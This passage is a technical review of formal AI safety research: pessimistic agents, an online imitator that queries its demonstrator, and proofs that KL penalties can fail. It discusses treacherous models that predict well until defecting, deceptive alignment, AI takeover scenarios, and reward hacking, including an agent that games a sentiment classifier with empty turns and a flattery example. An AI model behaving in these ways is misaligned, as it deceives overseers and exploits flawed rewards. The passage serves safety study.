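All of these results depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the class. If it is not, $w(\mu)$ is 0 and the safety bound gives no guarantee. Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, were working on this problem at about the same time. They presented their theory, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning.

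An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, unlike an ordinary world-model, can leave some observations unspecified. For example, it might require every even-numbered observation to be 0 and put no constraint on the odd-numbered ones. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions that are the same for the even-numbered observations and differ for the rest. The agent values a policy by its result under the least favourable distribution in the set. It can learn and use the part of the environment that follows a rule, even if the whole environment is far too complex for it to represent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends this approach when the model class may be wrong, or when the environment may respond to the agent's policy, because an average over the agent's hypotheses may then be the wrong thing to maximise.

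In the discussion under the introduction to the sequence, Cohen linked to the pessimism paper and told Kosoy that they seemed to be thinking along very similar lines. After reading part of it, Kosoy replied that the two theories were very different, because the paper assumes realizability and uses pessimism to avoid traps, while infra-Bayesianism drops realizability and has, to a first approximation, nothing to do with traps. Cohen accepted that the results were of different kinds, but pointed out that the paper's rule for choosing actions does not depend on realizability and resembles the infra-Bayesian rule. Kosoy agreed that both choose the policy with the best worst case, and thought there might be some way to merge them.

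The two agents are similar, but they apply the worst case at different levels. Cohen and Hutter's agent has complete world-models and takes the worst of the most probable ones. As evidence comes in, these models converge along the agent's path, so the pessimism mainly affects untried actions. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and still uses a prior to average across hypotheses. Kosoy has explained that it is therefore not pessimistic about everything it has not yet settled. If it learns a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds, it plans accordingly. It assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. That makes it better suited to a world too complex to model, but it lacks the protection Cohen and Hutter wanted, a general reason to avoid actions merely because they are untried.

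## 2021 to 2022: imitating a person when nothing can be reset

The pessimistic agent still pursues a reward, so it may combine familiar actions in ways its mentor hardly ever would. An imitation learner has no reward and instead tries to choose each action with the same probability as the person it watches, the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns while it acts in a general environment and hands decisions back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. JMLR published the final version a year later (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability, with the imitator in charge, of events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time.

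### Why earlier theory needed restarts

An imitator's mistakes change what it sees next. If a self-driving car drifts onto the verge, it is somewhere the demonstrator never drove, so it has no example to copy and may make a worse mistake. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because its predictions don't affect which example comes next.

According to Cohen and colleagues, all earlier theorems on imitation assumed repeated episodes of a fixed length $T$. Each episode starts afresh, so the learner can practise as often as it needs to, and no mistake lasts beyond its episode. They compare such a learner to a driver who gets a new car after every crash.

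When the learner could restart, theorists could reduce imitation to classification, a problem they already understood. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator meets. Its errors over an episode can add up to about $T^2\varepsilon$, because it has $T$ chances to make a first mistake and each one can spoil up to $T$ later steps. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 1 error in an episode of 100 steps but 100 errors in an episode of 1,000. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that lowers the bound to $T\varepsilon$ if the learner can more or less recover from its mistakes. In the same year, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proved that an imitator using a classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ loses value at most proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, provided that some deterministic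 policy does about as well as the demonstrator's.

In a 2014 JMLR paper, Kshitij Judah and colleagues let the learner decide when to ask for a demonstrated action. This reduced the number of demonstrated actions it needs from the order of $T^3/\varepsilon$ to the order of $T\log(T^3/\varepsilon)$. For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the number drops from 100 million to about 1,800.

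All of these bounds get worse as $T$ grows, and an imitator that is never reset faces a single endless episode. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell came closer to covering this case in 2011 with a reduction to online learning, where a learner's average error over its lifetime goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this result applies, because the online learners it relies on are designed for tasks drawn from a fixed distribution, and an imitator's tasks change whenever its behaviour does.

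### Taking the lowest probability

The new imitator keeps a countable class of demonstrator-models, each a policy $\pi$ with a prior weight $w(\pi)$. It applies Bayes' rule only after steps on which the demonstrator acted, because its own actions are not evidence of what the demonstrator would do. It does not need a world-model.

At each step it ranks the models by their current weight. A model belongs to the top set $\Pi_t^\alpha$ if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

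$$\pi^i(a\mid h_{<t})=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_t^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}).$$

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The remainder is the query probability,

$$\theta_t=1-\sum_a \pi^i(a\mid h_{<t}),$$

and with that probability the demonstrator chooses the action.

Suppose a driving imitator has three models of its demonstrator.

| | Weight | Brake | Steer | Accelerate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
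| Model A | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Model C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Imitator with α = 0.05 | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Imitator with α = 0.005 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With $\alpha=0.05$, model C has too little weight to be in the top set, and the imitator queries the person one time in five. With $\alpha=0.005$, C is in the top set and contradicts the other two models so completely that the imitator always queries. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes the imitator more cautious but requires more queries.

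A model in the top set can lower the imitator's probability of taking an action but never raise it. C assigns probability 1 to the demonstrator accelerating, but this cannot make the imitator accelerate while A is also in the set. This is the pessimistic agent's rule applied to the probabilities of actions instead of the values of plans.

If A is the true policy and $\alpha=0.05$, the car steers with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, counting the demonstrator's own choices, while the demonstrator alone would steer with probability 0.3. The ratio is 1.2, or $1+\theta_t$, and it can't exceed $1+\theta_t$ while the true policy is in the top set. The proof of the main theorem relies on this bound.

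### Five theorems

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy $\pi^d$, let $|\mathcal A|$ be the number of actions, and let $E$ be the event that the true policy is in the top set at every step. One quantity appears in nearly all the bounds:

$$s=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Cohen and colleagues prove the following.

1. **Limited querying.** The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite: $\mathbb E\sum_t\theta_t^3\le s$.
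2. **The top models contain the truth.** $P(E)\ge 1-\alpha/w$.
3. **Predictive convergence.** Let $d_t$ be the sum, over all actions, of the differences between the imitator's probabilities and the demonstrator's at step $t$. If $\alpha<w$, then $\mathbb E\big[\sum_t d_t^3\mid E\big]\le s/(1-\alpha/w)$.
4. **KL bound.** Over the first $t$ steps, and given $E$, the KL divergence from the imitator's histories to the demonstrator's is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}/(1-\alpha/w)^2-\log(1-\alpha/w)$.
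5. **Preserving unlikeliness.** Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, and let $p$ be its probability with the demonstrator acting throughout. With the imitator acting, the probability that $B$ and $E$ both happen is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

The first theorem implies that the query probability goes to zero, but as with BoMAI, the demonstrator may have to stay available indefinitely. For example, the theorem allows a query probability of $t^{-0.34}$ at step $t$, which would leave the demonstrator handling about 14,000 of the first million steps. Under the fourth theorem, the total divergence can keep growing, but the average per step shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$. The bound in the fifth goes to zero as $p$ does, but only about as fast as a negative power of the logarithm of $1/p$.

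The last two theorems also need the environment and the demonstrator to be "fair", meaning that neither reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action.

Earlier work measured failure by a loss with a fixed maximum. Cohen and colleagues object that such a loss can give nearly equal weight to two increases in risk that differ greatly in harm. People tolerate one-in-ten risks but keep devastating events far below 1%, so an imitator that raises one event's probability from 1% to 2% does much less harm than one that raises another event's probability from one in a billion to 1%. The fifth theorem is designed to keep the probability of rare events low, however bad they are.

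### Why the top models converge

The proof of the first theorem starts with plain sequence prediction, where the learner sees every symbol.

1. Take the $n$ models with the highest weight and average their predictions. This average approaches the truth for much the same reason as the full Bayesian mixture does. The expected sum of its squared errors over all time is at most $6/w+3$.
2. A single model's prediction can be worked out from two such averages. Suppose the top model has 80% of the weight of the top two and predicts 0.48, while their average is 0.50. The second model must then predict (0.50 − 0.8 × 0.48) / 0.2 = 0.58. If the truth is 0.50, an error of 0.02 in the top model goes with an error of 0.08 in the second.
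3. The smaller a model's share of the weight, the more this calculation can magnify errors. A share of at least $\alpha$ keeps the magnification of squared errors to the order of $1/\alpha^2$.
4. At most about $1/\alpha$ models can have such a share, so adding up their errors contributes another factor of $1/\alpha$. The total is $\alpha^{-3}(24/w+12)$.
5. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which it does with probability $\theta_t$. The disagreement among the models is also $\theta_t$, and its square is $\theta_t^2$. Multiplying the two gives the cube in the theorem, and the step from single actions to their sum adds the factor $|\mathcal A|$.

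The second theorem uses the martingale argument from the 2020 paper, which shows that the probability of the true policy's weight ever falling from $w$ to $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. The third theorem then follows easily, because while the true policy is in the top set, each of the imitator's probabilities is no higher than the demonstrator's, and the gaps add up to at most $\theta_t$.

For the fifth, multiply the factors $1+\theta_t$ over all steps. The product limits how much likelier any history can become, and it stays small if there are few queries. But the first theorem limits queries only on average, and a rare event might consist of exactly those histories in which the imitator asks far more than usual. Allowing for this, the proof finds that the probability $x$ of $B$ and $E$ together satisfies

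$$x\,e^{-(t^2s/x)^{1/3}}\le p.$$

Solving for $x$ gives the theorem. Setting $x=1$ gives $p=e^{-(t^2s)^{1/3}}$. The theorem constrains only events rarer than this, because the inequality allows any likelier event to be certain.

### A travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency with 17 possible actions and about 531,000 demonstrator-models. They set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$ and ran the simulation for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. The imitator queried the demonstrator 487 times per run on average, or on about 1.5% of steps, and never lost a client.

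With such a small $\alpha$, the imitator dismisses a model only after very strong evidence against it. If only two models remain, with equal weights, and the wrong one gives each of the demonstrator's choices half the probability that the true one does, the imitator drops the wrong one after 47 queries. For a search that started with half a million models, 487 queries is a good result. The safety record is harder to judge from 20 runs, since an imitator that lost a client in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without losing one.

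### How tight the bounds are

With a uniform prior over the 531,441 models, the first theorem limits the expected sum of cubed query probabilities to

$$17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\approx2.2\times10^{50}.$$

A cubed probability is never larger than the probability itself, so the sum in the simulation averaged at most about 487, and the bound is too high by a factor of at least $10^{47}$. Each step adds at most 1 to the sum, so the theorem excludes nothing until step $2.2\times10^{50}$, which is more steps than anyone could run.

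The fifth theorem is no better in a much smaller case. With two actions, $w=0.1$, $\alpha=0.001$ and 100 steps, $s=2\times10^9\times252$, about $5.04\times10^{11}$, and $(t^2s)^{1/3}$ is about 171,450. The theorem therefore gives a bound below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below $e^{-171{,}450}$, or about $10^{-74{,}460}$. For an event with probability $10^{-100{,}000}$, the bound is 0.41.

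A cruder argument gives a stronger bound here. Since $\theta_t$ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability of a history, so $B$ and $E$ together have a probability of at most $2^t p$. Over 100 steps, this limits events rarer than about $10^{-30}$. The theorem's threshold is better only in runs longer than about 1.5 trillion steps. The KL bound is also weaker than the doubling argument over 100 steps, allowing about 175,000 nats instead of about 70.

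Most of the slack comes from $\alpha^{-3}$. Giving the demonstrator control for an initial period would help little, because raising $w$ to 0.5 in this example makes $s$ only about four times smaller. The factor $1+\theta_t$ also adds slack. When the imitator is certain to ask, the demonstrator makes the choice, so no history becomes more likely, but the proof still allows a history's probability to double on that step.

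The second theorem, by contrast, is informative. While the truth is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own that has probability zero under the demonstrator. An event that could never happen under the demonstrator therefore has a probability of at most $\alpha/w$ over the imitator's whole life. This bound is 1% in the small example and about five in a billion in the travel agency example. Unlike the pessimistic agent's bound, it does not depend on how complex the event is. But it covers only events whose probability under the demonstrator is exactly zero, and few human mistakes are strictly impossible.

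The same 1% is a problem for events that are merely rare. The fifth theorem covers only cases where the truth stays in the top set, so in the worst case the imitator's total risk is the theorem's bound plus $\alpha/w$. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that it would be strange for most bad events to be correlated with the truth leaving that set. That seems reasonable for an earthquake, but less so for harm that the imitator causes because it no longer predicts the demonstrator correctly.

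### What has to be true of the demonstrator

The imitator needs realizability only for the demonstrator, a much weaker requirement than a correct model of the world. Cohen announced the paper in February 2021 in a forum post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where he pointed out that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, while AIXI cannot be bigger than a world that contains it. The class must still include a policy that gives exactly the right probability to everything the person might do after any history. If no model does, $w$ is zero and none of the five theorems gives a useful guarantee.

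Fairness is also a real restriction on people. A demonstrator who gets bored between queries, or who trusts the machine more as it improves, violates it by reacting to the record of who acted. Vanessa Kosoy added under the post that a user taking an action and a machine taking it are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

The paper acknowledges that training never ends, since the imitator can always ask the demonstrator again. It also describes the bound in the fifth theorem as weaker than hoped, because the proof could not exclude rare events in which the imitator asks unusually often. Cohen wrote in the post that the bounds could probably be much tighter, and asked for help tightening them. When asked whether the approach could keep the probability of a catastrophe barely above the demonstrator's own, Cohen thought it could but had not proved it,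 and was 75% confident that the fault lay in the proof technique and not in the algorithm.

The imitator also has to keep track of every model that might matter, which no large system does. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes the imitator as a base policy for a reinforcement learner but leaves open how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation.

### Models that wait for their moment

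The title of Cohen's post refers to the inner alignment problem, in which a training process may select a model that is an agent with its own aims. Such a model, called a mesa-optimizer, could predict well until a false prediction would serve those aims. To guard against this, Cohen's imitator asks for help whenever plausible models disagree. A treacherous model can then cause a query, but it can't cause a disaster while the true model is also in the top set. The query exposes the false prediction, and the imitator gives the treacherous model less weight.

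Paul Christiano asked how many queries this would take. Suppose there are $N$ models of a deterministic person, and each of the $N-1$ wrong ones makes a different mistake about when disaster is near. In the worst case, the imitator has to ask about all $N$ decisions, so the number of queries grows in proportion to $1/w$. Christiano put $w$ below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a person. Cohen agreed that the dependence was at least this bad and that the paper's bound was worse.

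Cohen thought the worst case was unrealistic, at least for the early queries. Most wrong models would fail immediately on real data, and as long as at least half of them fail at each query, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. That would leave the true model and the treacherous ones, which predict perfectly until they act. Kosoy sketched an algorithm for this stage. If the treacherous models have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$ and the true one has at least $\delta$, a deterministic demonstrator has to answer roughly $\log(1/\epsilon)+\epsilon/\delta$ queries. Christiano agreed that this settled the deterministic case and expected something like $(\epsilon/\delta)^2$ for a person who acts with some randomness.

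The ratio of $\epsilon$ to $\delta$ therefore decides whether the approach is usable, and Christiano and Cohen disagreed about its size. Christiano thought that if models are a trillion bits long, an honest one might easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about $2^{100}$. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, since a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for instance if it first computes that subroutine and then runs it. Wei Dai had raised much the same doubt about BoMAI in 2019. Nobody has settled it since, and the theorems don't resolve it because they take $w$ as given.

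Another commenter objected that the paper avoided the problem by assuming the imitator was a perfect Bayesian, when real systems are neural networks whose training nobody fully controls. Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating also selects models and can select a treacherous one, so the paper does address a version of the problem. The commenter accepted this, but still thought most of the danger came from how training differs from Bayesian updating. Shah agreed that the paper mostly leaves out what makes inner alignment hard in practice. "Solution" was too strong a word for the title, given these gaps and the size of the bounds, but asking when plausible models disagree is a real approach to the problem.

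### Two abstracts

The first abstract, which Cohen quoted in the February 2021 post, is dismissive of earlier work. It says that no existing work gives formal guidance on how to make events unfold as they would under the demonstrator. It also says that earlier authors only studied settings with restarts, which made learning "unusually easy" and meant no mistake could matter very much.

The JMLR abstract gives existing work more credit. It says that formal guidance exists for the special setting of environments that restart, and only that none exists outside it. This is more accurate, since Ross, Syed, Schapire and Judah all proved how well an imitator can do in that setting. The abstract is also more explicit about safety, with a new final sentence suggesting that if any of the unlikely events count as "dangerous", the imitator is relatively "safe".

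### Is imitation safe in general?

Few developers would build an imitator that stops to ask whenever half a million models disagree. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) later argued that ordinary imitation is also unlikely to end in catastrophe. It appeared in *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes for a general readership in the field. A manuscript had circulated since at least April 2024, when Vasco Grilo (2024) shared it in a forum post.

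In the manuscript of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would be imitating a person very badly on both counts, which an advanced imitator should not do. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise must explain how it would happen, with every step plausible, and they reject all six explanations they examine. Their argument does not rely on the 2022 theorems, which the manuscript does not cite.

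Three of the stories involve an agent that forms inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing where to direct attention, that such choices serve a goal, and that most goals are easier to reach with control over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the inner agent's choices have only ever affected a computation, which ends when it outputs the prediction. A model in which those choices affect nothing else fits all the agent's experience and is simpler than one in which they reach the outside world through a particular computer. The agent would therefore have no reason to try to influence the outside world. BoMAI's memory cell raised the same problem, but BoMAI needed a special prior to favour the harmless model, while here Cohen and Hutter rely on an ordinary preference for simpler models.

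Yudkowsky also argued, in 2023, that anything able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that a planning subroutine only outputs a plan. It might work out which emails would get a factory built, but nothing happens unless something sends them. The imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would do. People's planning is also fairly lazy, so an accurate simulation of it would not include a search for ways to control the world.

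The remaining scenario is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. An agent inside the network imitates well during training so that the training process doesn't change its parameters, then pursues its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also doubt that the agent could protect its parameters this way. Another part of the network must compute what a person would do, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve the result. They write, "A rock could do that." They therefore expect training to replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture, and an agent that shares all its parameters with the imitating part is harder to rule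 out.

The other three stories involve a wrong explanation of the training data. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might come to believe that intelligent beings in a simulated universe were broadcasting its data and would at some point broadcast something harmful. He considers this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to choose which world to imitate and where in it to look, so a hypothesis that picks from the same range of worlds directly, without the beings, should be simpler. They think Christiano once conceded part of this, but report that later conversations left the matter unclear. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy had taken the opposite view, that a hypothesis with the beings could compress the data well because it explains why the predictor is in a position worth attacking.

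David Krueger proposed in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" may be a shorter description of someone's behaviour than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world, so the data would refute the shorter description. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story, an AI comes to see itself as a character in a tale about a superintelligence and acts the part. The reply to this scenario is that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that author would write a story without a working plan.

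These replies are strongest where the imitator's data resemble the situation it is in. One reader of the manuscript objected that nobody has data on what a person would do with sudden power over everyone else, and that some people would surely use it to rule. The same reader still thought imitation was probably safe, but for a different reason, which was that it is unlikely to produce such power. A defender of the paper answered that even a tyrant would be unlikely to want everyone dead, and that many imitators would exist at once, none of which would become all-powerful overnight. The 2022 imitator handles new situations by asking for help, but an ordinary supervised learner has to extrapolate, and the manuscript gives no bound on how badly it might do so.

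Researchers also disagree about how capable an imitator could become. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says imitation has many of the safety benefits its authors want, but sees no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it copies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it could. Developers train one system on nearly everything people have written, rather than on a single person, and the system can also use fast search, software tools and copies of itself. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't strictly require imitators to stay at human level, because it concerns what they would choose to do. But a very fast imitator with many copies would meet more situations for which no human example exists, where the argument has the least support.

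Cohen and Hutter think long-term planning agents are dangerous enough that governments will have to restrict their spread. They want regulators to treat imitation learners separately, so that disputes over burdensome rules for these safer systems don't delay rules for planning agents. The distinction is less clear for a system that starts as an imitator and then learns to pursue a reward than for one that only imitates.

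## 2024 to 2025: why staying close to a predictive model may not keep an agent safe

Developers first train most large language models to predict text that people have written, which makes them imitators, and then use reinforcement learning to train them to earn a reward. Many add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the imitator. Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (UAI 2025) that this safeguard can fail, because a predictor that allows for a very wide range of possibilities always gives at least a small probability to simple behaviour in a situation it has not seen before.

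### The penalty

Call the imitator the base policy, $\pi_0$. KL regularisation means training a new policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[r(x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the outputs $x$ that $\pi$ produces. The KL divergence is the average, over those outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$. The designers choose $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of divergence.

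Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever output has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would ruin a language model even if the reward were perfect, because the model would lose its variety. The penalty also has a safety purpose. Rewards are imperfect, and the outputs with the very highest reward are often ones that exploit a mistake in it.

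Suppose a model can give an honest answer, which earns a reward of 0.5, or a flattering one, which fools the rater and earns 1. The base policy gives the flattering answer 1% of the time.

| λ | Probability of the flattering answer | KL divergence from the base policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

A policy that always flatters has a divergence of only $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. If the base policy had flattered one time in a million, that divergence would be 13.8 nats, and training with $\lambda=0.1$ would leave the probability of flattery at about 0.00015. If the base policy never flattered, no policy with a finite divergence could flatter. The protection therefore depends on how unlikely the bad behaviour is under the base policy.

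Other measures of distance protect less. For example, designers could limit the total probability that the agent shifts from some courses of action to others. The UAI paper proves that only actions with the highest expected reward would then become more likely. With a limit of 5%, an agent could have a 5% chance of doing something its base policy would never do, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of a trusted person.

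### Close to the model, far from the person

Designers want to keep the agent close to a trusted person, but they have only a model of that person. KL divergence is not symmetric, and training the model makes it small in a different direction from the one needed to keep the agent close to the person.

Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the model gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the person to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model appears to predict the person very well. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes presses the button.

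The main theorem of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that in new situations the model's 1% need not shrink to almost nothing, even with more data.

### Why a Bayesian predictor leaves room

The imitator in the theorem is the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ over all computable predictors, with weights that favour short programs. It is conditioned on the first $k$ actions, which trusted people choose. An optimiser then takes over, with a utility function $U$ (such as total reward) and a limit on its divergence from $\xi$ over its whole remaining lifetime.

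Let $E$ be an unprecedented event that has just happened, after history $h$. Let $v$ be any number below the highest expected utility the optimiser could now achieve, as judged by $\xi$. The theorem states that some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility above $v$ and a divergence from $\xi$ of at most $\Delta$ bits, where

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest program, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The factor in the published statement is slightly looser than the proof supports.

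1. Take any hypothesis $\nu$ about how the people choose their actions. Write a second program, $\nu'$, that behaves like $\nu$ until $E$ has happened. From then on, it searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows that policy.
2. The second program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of $\nu$.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the people do. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the ratio of their weights, however much data arrives.
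4. Every hypothesis has a twin like this. Since all the weights add up to 1, the twins together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$.
5. Once $E$ has happened, all the twins predict the same high-reward policy. The mixture therefore gives any future course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that this policy gives it, which limits the divergence to $\Delta$ bits.

If $\Delta$ is 30, the imitator assigns the twins a probability of about one in a billion. The optimiser can switch to the high-reward policy with a total KL divergence from the imitator of 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, including everything it does afterwards. The trusted people might never behave that way, but the imitator has no data on what they do after $E$.

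Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior and the 2020 theorem on pessimism both use a hypothesis that copies another one until some event and then departs from it. The pessimistic agent is safe because it treats such hypotheses as possible dangers. A reward maximiser with a KL limit instead exploits them, because they may allow actions that the limit would otherwise rule out.

### How large the cost is

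The authors do not estimate $\Delta$ for a realistic case. For an agent that adds up its rewards, $K(U)$ is tiny, and $K(E)$ is small if the event is simple. The authors admit that the third term is harder to interpret. A rough count suggests it is modest, because $v$ can be any value slightly below the best. The program therefore needs only the approximate size of $\xi(h)$. If $\xi$ gives the history a probability of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is a trillion, writing down $n$ and two significant digits takes about 60 bits.

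An agent that runs long enough could make the switch even if $\Delta$ were much larger. At 1,000 bits, the switch would add 693 nats of divergence. An agent allowed to diverge by an average of 0.01 nats per token (a word or piece of a word) would reach that total allowance after about 69,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. The authors therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

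More training data helps little. The number of examples, $k$, does not appear in the bound, and more examples help mainly by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. The authors prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. However, their proof uses events such as reaching a time step whose number is very simple to describe, and the next such step could be extremely far off. An optimiser that can wait that long can still imitate the base policy, using none of its allowance, until something simple and new happens, and then use the whole allowance.

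The theorem is a safety result only on the further assumption that near-maximal reward is dangerous. The authors have in mind a real-world agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of it and has no safe way to do as well. They support this assumption with earlier theorems, including a 2020 proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that when resources are limited, optimising some of the things people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. If the assumption holds, designers have to keep the limit below $\Delta$, and the theorem doesn't cover how an agent would behave under so small a limit.

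Nobody can run the predictor in the theorem. The authors reply that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much probability a neural network leaves for such behaviour, so the authors ran an experiment to find out.

### A teacher who stops teaching

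The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, before any training on rewards. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens. The reward is plausible, since a good teacher often has cheerful students, but it is imperfect.

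Mixtral was also the base policy. The trained part of the agent was a single layer of weights that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted its probabilities for the next token. The authors first tried the usual fixed penalty but couldn't find a workable strength. Either the agent found a strategy good enough to make the penalty irrelevant, or it never learned anything. They instead built a network with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. The authors discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

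When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student then usually sent empty replies too, and the classifier rated each of these as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent fitted many of them into an episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the agent to force complete silence, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats to move the conversation that way, with moderate success. In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence.

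The authors had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first teacher in each pair won, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

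When the authors doubled the episode length without raising the budget, the average divergence per token fell, but the behaviour did not become more normal. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 times. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them, as the theorem would predict. But this is a guess about Mixtral's training data, because nobody counted how often such conversations appear in it.

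The experiment supports part of the argument, because the optimiser found a simple behaviour that its base policy rarely produced and kept to it with little penalty. The proof also needs the behaviour to be simple *because* it earns the most reward. The experiment does not confirm this, since silence is simple for other reasons. The conversation also contained no unprecedented event. A model's tendency to continue any repeated pattern could explain the result, and the authors acknowledge that the experiment does not directly validate the theorem.

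One commenter on a forum post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier fail. In both cases, an optimiser finds a small permitted change that has a large effect. The commenter suggested measuring how normal an output looks at several scales, including in summary, because an odd conversation might look normal token by token but odd when summarised.

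### Do developers still use the penalty?

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* states in its abstract that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularised to a purely predictive base policy. This was probably too broad when the paper appeared, and it is wrong now. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still includes the KL penalty in the standard recipe for training on human preferences. But a growing share of reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and many developers have dropped the penalty there.

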